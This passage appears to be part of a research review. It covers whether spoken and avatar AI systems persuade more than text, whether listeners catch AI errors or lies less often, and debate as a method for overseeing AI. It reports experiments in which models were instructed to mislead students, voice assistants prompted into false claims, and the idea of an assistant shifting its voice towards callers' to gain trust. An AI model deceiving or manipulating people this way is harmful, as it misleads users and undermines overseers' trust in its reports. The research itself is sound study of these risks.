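| Unnamed woman | 0.40* | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Text chatbot | – | – | −0.05 |

An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

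The most useful comparison is between the unnamed woman and the chatbot, because they had the same ordinary identity, similar instructions and the same facts about packaging. The whale described changes to its Arctic home, and the imitation of Thunberg challenged people to live up to their values, so their results combine the effect of the medium with the effect of what they said. The woman's advantage over the chatbot was 0.40 products (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). The width of this interval implies a standard deviation of about one product within each group, so the advantage was about 0.4 standard deviations. That is five times Wittenberg and colleagues' estimate of video's effect on agreement with political advertisements, although a choice of shampoo is probably easier to change than a political opinion.

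Even this comparison cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the face. People in the avatar group saw a picture, heard a synthetic voice and spoke their answers, while people in the chatbot group did none of these, so any of the three could have made the difference. For example, saying "I could buy refills" aloud may commit people more than typing it. Facial movement cannot explain the result, because the avatars were still images. To separate the three components fully, researchers would need eight groups, one for each combination of picture or no picture, voice or text, and speaking or typing.

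The wording may also have differed, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies, while the voice company ElevenLabs provided the platform for the spoken conversations. An automated analysis labelled 84% of the chatbot's passages as encouraging people to reflect, compared with 72% of the unnamed woman's. Greater credibility is not an obvious explanation, since people rated the two equally credible on average.

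A more serious doubt is that some participants must have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. They talked about packaging for five minutes and then immediately chose between products that differed in packaging, without buying anything. A spoken conversation may also have made them more eager to oblige. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge this possibility. They had planned to test whether avatars did better than the other conditions, but had not listed these exact comparisons with the chatbot in advance.

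The advantage was also narrow, as the avatar of an unnamed woman did not significantly improve general environmental attitudes compared with either the chatbot or no conversation. No avatar changed people's support for climate policies, their willingness to share climate information, or the share of a bonus they pledged to a climate cause.

About half the participants returned two months later. Only those who had talked with the whale still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the group without a conversation. Some participants had talked with their assigned AI again in the meantime, so this isn't purely the lasting effect of one conversation. The whale's result also doesn't show whether the medium's advantage lasted, because the whale differed from the chatbot in much more than its voice. The difference between the unnamed woman and the chatbot was about 0.3 products at follow-up,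 close to the original 0.4, but only 46 and 52 people remained in these groups, too few to distinguish 0.3 from zero.

### A smaller experiment with no clear difference

*Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between text, voice and avatar. Its 92 participants talked with an AI for seven to ten minutes. In three of the four groups, the AI simulated the participant 30 years older, using memories that Claude 4 invented from what the participant had written about their life and hopes. One of these groups typed, another heard replies in a clone of their own voice, and the third also saw an aged portrait of themselves whose lips and face moved with the speech. The control group talked to an AI with a neutral voice and face.

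The main measure was how connected people felt to their future selves. Compared with the control group, the score was 0.76 points higher with voice, 0.74 with the avatar and 0.60 with text. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that people can benefit from such a conversation without an avatar, and that a text system can achieve comparable results.

That conclusion goes further than the data, because each group had only 23 people. The number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations is roughly

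n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

An experiment needs about 98 people per group to detect a difference of 0.4, the size of the unnamed woman's advantage over the chatbot. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn had 95 per group. With 23 per group, researchers can expect to detect only differences of about 0.85 or more and would miss a difference of 0.4 about three times in four, so the two experiments' results are compatible.

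The smaller experiment leaves open whether the avatar raised vividness, meaning how clearly people could picture their future selves, more than text did. Compared with the control group, text raised vividness by 0.86 points and the avatar raised it by 1.08. The reported standard errors suggest a margin of error of about half a point either way on this 0.22-point difference. The avatar may therefore have added nothing to the effect of text, or it may have added as much as 0.7 points.

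This design separates the effects of voice and facial movement better than the larger experiment does, because the text group also saw the aged portrait. The text and voice conditions therefore differed only in sound and speech, and the voice and avatar conditions only in the movement of the face. The voice added 0.16 points to the feeling of connection and 0.02 to vividness. Movement lowered connection by 0.02 points and raised vividness by 0.20. None of these differences is reliable, but a repeat with several hundred people could show whether voice and movement have separate effects, which the larger experiment cannot. The two papers also use "avatar" differently. The still picture with a voice that Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn call an avatar is close to what Albrecht and colleagues call the voice condition.

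The medium also changed what people talked about. In the text conversations, 53% of messages were about careers and business. Reflections on life and the future were more common with the avatar (31%) and voice (26%) than with text (19%). Wittenberg and colleagues gave viewers and readers the same words, but when people converse with an AI, the medium can affect them directly or by changing the conversation. Simply comparing the groups doesn't separate these two effects. Researchers could estimate the second by giving new participants only the transcripts from each group. If transcripts of the spoken conversations persuaded readers more than transcripts of the typed ones, the words would explain at least part of the difference.

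Albrecht and colleagues emphasise another result, that people who found the conversation more persuasive also came to feel more connected to their future selves (r = 0.39). They take this to suggest that the quality of a conversation matters more than its form. But people rated the conversation after it ended, so those who felt changed by it may have called it persuasive for that reason.

### Voice tests without a comparable text group

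OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of how persuasive the model's voice was. More than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race listened to a political audio clip or had a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker, and then answered questions about which party they would prefer. The AI's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human. A week later, the AI's effect had almost disappeared, with effect sizes of 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips.

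OpenAI classified GPT-4o's voice as a low persuasion risk and its text as a medium one, but the tests do not show that it was more persuasive in writing, because they measured different things. For text, the researchers asked for opinions on political topics and compared the AI with articles by professional writers. For voice, they asked about party preference and compared the AI with human speech.

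The choice of human comparison alone could produce such a gap. Suppose an AI shifts opinions by 6 points in both text and speech, while human writers shift them by 6 and human speakers by 9. The AI would then have 100% of the human effect in text but only 67% in speech, even though speaking made it no less persuasive. GPT-4o is also an old model now, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models.

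*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which GPT-5 argued against people's views on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". In the standard version, 32 people typed. In an audio version, 24 people could speak, and they heard the AI's replies in clips of up to 30 seconds. Both groups changed their minds significantly more than people who discussed an unrelated topic.

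This shows that an AI can persuade people aloud, but it is weak evidence about whether speech makes it more persuasive. The audio group saw a transcript during the conversation, so they received both speech and text. The groups were also so small that the researchers could expect to detect a difference between them only if it was about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger.

### Does it matter which voice the AI has?

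Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues used AI to study whether a speaker's gender affects persuasion. This is hard to test with human speakers because men and women may also word their arguments differently, and even trained actors cannot keep everything except their voices the same in a live conversation. An AI can follow the same instructions with a male or a female voice.

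*Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 4,300 US adults talked by phone with an AI about government spending on either national defence or aid to the poor. The researchers randomly gave the AI a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, and this made no meaningful difference to how much people changed their views. Women who took the calls tended to be more open to persuasion than men, and people shifted more on defence than on aid.

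This null result is much more informative than the one in *Future You*. If about half the participants heard each voice, the experiment could detect a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. But it compared two voices, so it does not show whether a phone call persuades people more than a text chat.

The average may hide smaller differences. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary from the research group, reports that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflict with gender stereotypes, but male voices were not. If there is no overall difference, this effect must be small, or female voices must have been slightly more persuasive in the other calls. Effects in part of a sample are less certain than effects in the whole sample, so this finding needs to be replicated.

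Jia's *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, a field experiment with customers of a voice chatbot, had a broadly similar result: no voice worked best for everyone. The apparent age of the voice had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with its emotional tone. Gentle and stern tones did better than a flirtatious one. The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether it was a weekend. Across so many combinations, some differences will appear by chance, so the lack of a universal best voice is probably a safer conclusion than any claim about which voice works best in a particular situation.

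How similar a voice is to the listener's may matter more than its gender. An article from the University of Cincinnati, *UC research* (2026), describes work by the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun on *timbre*, the quality that distinguishes two voices even when they have the same pitch and loudness. Hyun used voice-recognition methods to analyse more than 7,000 pitches to investors on the television programme *Shark Tank*. Entrepreneurs had more success with investors whose voices resembled their own. In more than 2,000 Kickstarter crowdfunding campaigns, speakers whose voices were close to the average for their audience raised more per contributor.

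People with similar voices might also be similar in age or background, so these results alone would not show that the voice was responsible. But in four experiments with advertisements, Hyun also found that people put more trust in voices that sounded similar or familiar. Scammers can already clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, so an AI could exploit this trust. A telephone assistant could in principle gradually shift its timbre towards each caller's during the call.

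*Future You* used a clone of the listener's own voice, the most similar voice possible, and still found no significant advantage over text. This is only weak evidence against Hyun's result because the groups were very small and none heard the same simulated self in a stranger's voice, which would have isolated the effect of similarity.

### Why a text AI beat expert persuaders

The most detailed evidence on why an AI persuades comes from typed conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. They did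 not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, received pay for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, while the AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points.

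The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed somebody's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Their results improved by one point, which could easily be chance. The researchers also made the AI write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters had, which removed its advantage over the coached debaters.

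| | Words per message | Seconds before each reply | Persuasive effect, compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | – |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information faster. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders no longer differed significantly in persuasiveness. The restriction also lowered people's ratings by about 12 points each for argument strength and how much they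 had learned, but by only 6 or 7 for feeling understood and enjoyment.

This is good evidence that the amount of information matters, but it does not prove that the claims themselves persuade people. The restriction made the AI both slower and briefer, and either change might have been enough to produce the effect. The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation. Perhaps each claim persuades a little, or more claims make people more likely to come across the one argument that appeals to them, or people take a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case.

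Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Would speech slow an AI down?

If an AI persuades by supplying a lot of information quickly, speech could make it less persuasive, because people can read faster than they normally talk. A typical reading speed is about 250 words a minute, while the speakers in experiments by Chaiken and by Bogaard and colleagues talked at roughly 150.

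In a typical conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an unrestricted AI sent six messages totaling about 1,760 words, which take seven minutes to read and almost twelve to say aloud. A voice AI could say about 1,050 words in the same seven minutes. If its claims fell in proportion, it would make 22 claims instead of the text AI's 37.

The effect of claims was roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling adds about the same amount. The cut from 37 claims to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points, so a cut from 37 to 22 should cost

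4.2 × ln(37/22) / ln(37/12) ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

On this estimate, a voice AI would lose a seventh of its persuasive effect. Its lead over human experts would shrink more, because people speak faster than they type. The debaters typed only about 34 words a minute, counting time spent reading and thinking. If they could speak at 150 words a minute without running out of facts, they would supply as much information as the AI. Champion debaters can perhaps do that, but most people cannot.

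None of the experiments described here tests this prediction, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave speech to future research. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Listeners may take in a larger share of the claims because they can't skim a 294-word message as readers can. The restricted AI also made people wait a minute and a half for each reply, whereas a voice system answers almost at once (GPT‑4o took about a third of a second in 2024). If the AI was less persuasive partly because of the wait, speech would reduce persuasion less than estimated. But people may find 22 claims harder to follow by ear than on a page, as Chaiken's students did with a difficult argument. Developers also tend to keep spoken replies short to sound natural, which would reduce the number of claims further.

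*Whale You Go Green?* found that speaking avatars were more persuasive than text, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because its text chatbot had no information advantage over the avatars. The logs of all its conversations imply an average of about 30 words per turn, counting both sides. The researchers told every version of the AI to mention one comparison about refills when relevant, and otherwise to give figures only if asked. When neither medium carries many facts, the sound of a voice or the act of speaking could easily matter more than how quickly each medium delivers information.

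GPT-4o's results fit the prediction better, because it was less persuasive than people when both spoke. But the model's age explains this at least as well.

Researchers could test this directly, without human persuaders, by randomly assigning people to an AI that speaks, an AI that shows its whole message at once, or an AI that reveals its text at 150 words a minute. Comparing the two text groups would show how much the slower pace reduces persuasion, and comparing the slow text with the voice would show how much sound adds or takes away. The experiment would need nearly 1,600 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. That is far more than either of the direct comparisons had, but Hackenburg and colleagues' study had enough people to fill all three groups.

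### Opinions and actions

An AI that changes people's stated opinions may not change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier research in which an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The prediction about speech therefore applies mainly to opinions. If persuading people to sign a petition or give money depends less on the number of facts, the slowness of speech should be less of a disadvantage.

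Hackenburg and colleagues did test one real action, donating to charity. After a text conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. For this test, the researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

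The evidence for voice and avatar systems is thinner. In *Whale You Go Green?*, the avatars changed which products people picked on a screen, but not the share of a bonus they pledged to a climate cause. The avatars had talked about packaging, and their effect did not spread to this other way of helping the environment. They had not asked for donations, so the result is little evidence of how a speaking fundraiser would do.

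Immediate results can also overstate an AI's long-term effect on people. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered again about policies, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. If a voice changed the immediate effect by 2 points, and that difference faded at the same rate as the AI's effect on policy views, only about 0.3 points would remain.

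A short-lived effect can still matter when people act on it immediately. A customer who hears from the telephone company's assistant that there is no fee may cancel during the call and regret it only when the bill arrives. To test whether the voice makes this more likely, the company could randomly offer customers who ask about leaving either a call or a text chat, then compare how many in each group cancel. Each group would have to include the customers who declined the offer, because people who agree to talk to an AI may differ from people who agree to type to one.

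## Does a speaking AI seem more honest?

How honest a telephone company's AI assistant seems partly determines whether callers act on what it tells them. Researchers have measured perceived honesty in different ways, and the results can disagree. *Rated trustworthiness* is how far people say they trust an AI or how credible they say its answers are. *Reliance* is whether they act on those answers. A third measure is whether people notice when the AI is wrong or lying, which researchers can test only by giving them both true and false answers.

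People's ratings of an AI's trustworthiness may not match how they act on what it says. A caller who rates an assistant 6 out of 7 for trustworthiness might still check the cancellation fee in the contract, while one who rates it 3 might cancel without checking because the contract is hard to get to. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a donation with an AI chatbot or another person, or receive no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations were about the same in every group.

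People can rely on an AI too little as well as too much. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) distinguishes overreliance, which is accepting an AI's incorrect answers, from underreliance, which is rejecting its correct ones. A voice that simply made people more trusting would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance. If the voice made errors harder to notice, people would be worse at deciding which answers to accept, however trusting they were.

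### Errors are harder to notice by ear

The clearest evidence comes from *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024). In two preregistered experiments, 399 and 398 people in Germany received six answers to everyday questions, such as how many bones the human body has or what to do on meeting a wolf. Half the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. One group read the answers as search results, and the other heard the same words from a smart speaker. Both groups rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was, from 1 to 7.

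Listeners gave higher credibility ratings than readers on average (5.66 against 5.44 in the first experiment, and 5.75 against 5.54 in the second). False information also lowered listeners' ratings only about three-fifths as much as readers'. In the researchers' statistical model, it lowered ratings by 0.36 points for listeners and 0.57 for readers in the first experiment, and by 0.31 and 0.50 in the second. Readers still gave the false answers an average of more than 5 out of 7.

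The source of an answer also seemed to matter less to listeners. In both experiments, they found answers without a source about as credible as answers from a reputable source. Readers rated answers without a source as less credible only in the first experiment, so this difference between listeners and readers is less certain. IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a report on Gaiser's doctoral research, adds that people who use smart speakers rarely question the answers.

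Utz suggests two reasons. People in a conversation tend to assume that what they hear is true without asking for sources, and they cannot go back over speech to look for inconsistencies as they can with writing. A text chatbot is conversational but leaves its words on the screen, so comparing it with a voice assistant helps separate the two explanations.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compares spoken and written answers in two preregistered experiments with 1,222 participants. People heard answers from a voice assistant, watched a chatbot type them out, or read them in an online encyclopedia. The words were the same each time, and half the answers contained mistakes. Some mistakes were contradictions that anyone could spot without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud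 noises near a wolf in order not to be noticed.

The table shows how well people distinguished the accurate answers from the flawed ones:

| | First experiment (556 people) | Second experiment (666 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant compared with encyclopedia | Worse (p < 0.001) | Worse (p = 0.008) |
| Voice assistant compared with typed chatbot | Worse (p = 0.02) | No clear difference (p = 0.67) |
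| Typed chatbot compared with encyclopedia | No clear difference (p = 0.21) | Worse (p = 0.03) |

People did reliably worse when listening to an assistant than when reading an encyclopedia. The two experiments disagree on the middle row, which compares a voice assistant with a typed chatbot and is the comparison a company choosing between them needs. The second experiment used four questions per person and the first used six, so the second measured each person less precisely. Anderl and colleagues think that listening and conversation both make errors harder to notice, which would put the typed chatbot between the voice assistant and the encyclopedia. That is plausible, but the evidence that a voice is worse than a chatbot is much weaker than the evidence that it is worse than a page of text.

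Readers did no better than listeners in the studies of human liars, but those studies set a different task from these. A lie about a holiday may contain nothing that gives it away, whereas bad advice about wolves conflicts with common sense or with the rest of the answer, and people who can reread the answer are more likely to notice. The company's reviewers probably handle both kinds of falsehood, since some false answers contradict something the assistant said earlier and others sound consistent.

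Participants in both studies only watched, read or listened to answers to somebody else's questions. Reviewers do something similar, but callers ask about their own contracts, so the results are less relevant to them.

Hearing an AI's answers can make them more credible even when people can also reread them. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans put 20 set questions to what they believed was an AI system. Everyone could read the answers, and some people also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Those who heard the voice rated the information as more accurate, though how much more varied by topic. They were no less likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere, and they rated the system about as trustworthy overall. The experiment did not compare true answers with false ones, so the voice may have made people more confident without making them worse at noticing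 mistakes.

### Trusting an answer and trusting the assistant

People can find a system's answers believable without trusting the system. In both of Anderl and colleagues' experiments, participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy in general than either kind of assistant, but found the same information less credible when it came from an encyclopedia. Asking people only how much they trust voice assistants could therefore miss a voice's effect on how believable individual answers seem, or even suggest the opposite effect.

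This may be one reason why surveys and experiments differ. In *Tool or Social Actor?*, Klein and Utz (2026) surveyed active users of conversational AI four times, with 618 people in the first wave and 485 in the last. Whether people mainly typed or spoke to the AI did not explain how credible they found it, but whether they saw it as a tool or a social actor did, partly because that view was related to how much they enjoyed using the AI and how intelligent it seemed. The survey measured how credible people rated the AI, not whether they relied on it or could spot its errors. People also chose whether to type or speak, and those who distrust spoken answers have probably gone back to typing.

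Studies disagree about whether a voice makes an AI seem more human, which is commonly assumed to make people trust it more. *Believing Anthropomorphism* found that people who heard the voice gave the system more human qualities. But in a preregistered experiment with 450 participants, a text assistant seemed more humanlike than a voice assistant, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Anderl and colleagues also found slightly higher scores for text in two experiments, though neither difference was significant. On a seven-point scale of how much people felt they were dealing with an intelligent being, the typed chatbot scored 3.72 and the voice assistant 3.41 in the first experiment, and 3.53 and 3.26 in the second.

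One possible explanation is that a fluent written reply could have come from a person, while listeners can hear in every sentence that a synthetic voice is not human. If so, the effect should weaken as voices improve on the Alexa voice that Anderl and colleagues recorded in 2023. Expectations may matter too. MSI's *How to Communicate With AI Agents* reports that people prefer to share information by voice with a human agent but by text with an AI, because they see text as the more authentic way for a machine to communicate.

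How an AI's voice sounds can affect trust, separately from whether the AI speaks at all. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that perceived warmth and competence both predicted trust in more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models.

*Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, from the University of Kansas, describes a similar effect on worries about security. People enjoyed assistants with humanlike voices more, and this enjoyment was associated with lower perceived security risk and less intention to stop using the assistant. These results are ratings and intentions, and they concern security rather than honesty. A customer may be willing to read a card number to a telephone assistant and still doubt what it says about a fee.

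Trust could also build up over weeks of use, which a short experiment would miss. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They found no significant effect of the assigned mode on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. If about a third of participants used each mode, the trial could have detected a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation between two modes, so a large effect on dependence over four weeks is unlikely.

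Clark (2025), summarizing the trial, notes that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign people to trust it, so dependence may just as easily lead to trust. Emotional dependence also differs from reliance on an AI's answers. Someone might talk to a chatbot every evening for company but never take its advice about money.

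### Faces and the uncanny valley

Adding a face does not necessarily make an AI seem more trustworthy. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots look more human, until they look almost human and make people uneasy. He thought people would warm to them again only when they could hardly tell them from a person. This dip in liking is called the *uncanny valley*.

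The uncanny valley is well known but hard to demonstrate. Researchers need a series of figures ranging from artificial to human, separate ratings of how human each one looks, and a dip in liking near the human end. Showing that one face unsettles people is not enough, because a picture can be unsettling for other reasons, as a picture of a corpse is. Critics of earlier work have asked for at least three levels of human likeness, and preferably five or more.

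Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust. Many found that people trusted uncanny agents less, but others found no significant effect, and several failed to produce an uncanny valley. The result may depend on whether an agent's face, voice and behaviour match, and on how people interact with it. Most of the studies used still images or imagined situations, few involved live interaction, and most measured trust by asking participants about it.

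The second limitation matters here because people's ratings can differ from their behaviour. Alipour and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which participants tended to report more trust in an agent that looked more human. But when deciding whether to take its advice, they went by how good the advice was. A slightly creepy avatar might likewise get poor ratings and still mislead as many callers as a charming one.

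Only one very small study here directly compares a voice alone with a voice and a face. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked ten psychology practitioners to play a distressed student and talk to AI systems that offered support. The practitioners rated their trust at 7.5 out of 10 with the voice alone and 7.05 with a virtual human. Each person gave only two ratings per condition, so chance could easily shift this difference by half a point either way. The two conditions also ran on different commercial products, so the face was probably not the only difference between them.

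The interviews are more useful than the averages. One participant said that a friendly face made it easier to talk, while others found the face distracting or its negative expressions upsetting. Another liked the voice alone because it let them imagine someone trustworthy. If people react this differently, an avatar could have an average effect close to zero and still matter a good deal to individuals.

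Current systems are also easy to recognise as AI. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of participants said they realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI agent, and only 1% never noticed. If there is an uncanny valley, many of today's avatars could still be in it.

### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

The best evidence on reliance comes from typed conversations. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students two-choice questions about physics, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI and could change their answers. The researchers told the AI, an older model called GPT-4.5, which answer to argue for. It was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. The researchers used the fifth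 conversation to measure how much students still relied on the AI.

In the third experiment, which had 420 participants, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students discussed the questions with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. Half of each group learned the correct answer after every question. The table shows how often the AI talked students out of their correct answer in the fifth conversation:

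| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback learned to ignore the bad assistant, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce its influence. The 10-point difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, which ended with a question students had felt unsure about, the assistant with the bad record persuaded 89% of students and the one with the perfect record persuaded 90%.

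Across the third experiment, the AI changed 42% of the final answers when it could argue its case in conversation, compared with 17% when it gave only the hint.

The students noticed some of the errors. In the earlier experiment without feedback, they said the bad assistant had been wrong more often than the good one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they relied on it just as much. They also did better when they knew something about the subject. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, on questions they felt sure about, they went with the AI's answer in 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

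Even students who got feedback, and so knew that the assistant kept getting things wrong, could not tell why. They rated the likelihood that it had made mistakes at 5.7 out of 7 and the likelihood that somebody had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The second explanation was true, because the model could answer the questions correctly when asked to. The company's reviewers would have the same difficulty if they had only the conversation.

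### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given people an AI's true and false statements as text, as audio and through an avatar, and asked them to judge its honesty. The studies above each cover part of the question:

| | Forms compared | Rated trust or credibility | Reliance | Noticing errors or lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaiser and Utz | Search result, smart speaker | Yes | No | Errors |
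| Anderl and colleagues | Encyclopedia, typed chatbot, voice | Yes | No | Errors |
| *Believing Anthropomorphism* | Text, text with voice | Yes | Intention to check | No |
| Klein and Utz | Mainly text, mainly voice | Yes | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Text, two voices | Yes, but not as a main outcome | Emotional dependence only | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Voice, voice with virtual human | Yes | No | No |
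| Jones and colleagues | Text only | Yes | Yes | Both |

A direct test would first need statements that are definitely lies. Like the traditional definition of lying, *Did you lie?* (2026) counts an AI's statement as a lie only if the AI believes it to be false. Researchers could therefore ask the AI each question without telling it to mislead, and keep only the questions it answers correctly. They could then have it say "there is no fee" both truthfully and as a lie, as in the test proposed earlier for speech-to-speech models. They could also add a third case in which it makes an honest mistake.

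Using identical words would test the leakage assumption, but the results would have little bearing on everyday use, where the words often contain clues. The experiment would therefore also need longer answers in the AI's own words, some with contradictions like the one about the wolf.

Getting an AI to say false things aloud is probably not difficult. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) prompted voice assistants to produce false claims. ChatGPT Voice produced them 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined.

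The researchers would record each answer once and present it to different people as a transcript, audio alone, audio with a still face, or audio with a moving face. Using the same recording keeps the words and voice constant. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes a tool that adds an avatar to a commercial voice AI. It suggests using recorded audio to separate a face's direct effect from its effect on the conversation.

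Half the people in each group should be able to reread or replay the answers, and the other half should get them only once, at the speed of speech. If listeners noticed fewer errors than readers only when they could not replay the audio, a replay button would fix the problem. If they noticed fewer even when they could replay it, something about hearing a voice would be making them less critical.

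Each person would then say whether a statement was true, an error or a lie, and rate how trustworthy the assistant seemed. The first answer gives separate measures of how well people tell the three apart (discrimination) and which answer they tend to favor (bias). To measure reliance, the researchers could pay a bonus for correct decisions about whether to cancel, and let people give up part of the bonus to look at the contract. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used another approach, planting plausible misinformation in a chatbot's replies and measuring how much of it reached people's finished work.

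The numbers are manageable. If each person judged 20 statements, half of them false, guessing would give scores with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points between two groups would then take

2 × (2.8 × 11.2 / 3)² ≈ 220 people per group,

or about 1,760 for all eight groups. Studies of human liars have often had too few speakers, but an AI can produce hundreds of answers in dozens of voices, so the result need not depend on one unusually sincere-sounding recording.

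A follow-up could repeat Jones and colleagues' experiment with spoken conversations. In the text version, people learned to distrust a bad assistant only when they found out the correct answers. If a spoken assistant sounded equally confident every time, people might need more corrections before they stopped believing it.

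## When AI systems debate before a human judge

A reviewer who has only the telephone assistant's answer about the fee cannot tell whether it was true. *Debate*, a proposed method of overseeing AI, adds a second AI that argues the opposite. One AI argues that the customer can leave for free, the other argues that leaving costs £90, and a human judge who has not read the contract picks a winner. If the second AI can quote the clause that sets the fee, the judge doesn't need to notice anything odd about the first one's manner.

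In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to check unaided. Two copies of a system take turns making short statements, a human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information, and training rewards the winner. Their central claim is that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is right, a system that learns to win also learns to be honest. This link between winning and honesty still matters in current plans. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) base their argument that an AI is safe on four claims, including that doing well in debates implies being mostly honest.

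Debates can be short because each side raises only the objection most likely to win. In Irving and colleagues' example, the judge doesn't have to compare every possible holiday destination. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks.

Complexity theory has an idealised version of this argument. A judge with limited computing time who can only check a proposed solution can solve problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can solve problems in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger and includes perfect play in many board games. The theorem assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure, so it does not show how often a tired or charmed person would choose the wrong side.

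Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game in which the judge had to decide whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters typed their arguments, and each could draw rectangles on a blank background and reveal one real pixel of the photograph. They found it extremely difficult to lie, because an opponent could expose a false claim about any pixel by revealing that pixel.

### Why open-ended arguments failed

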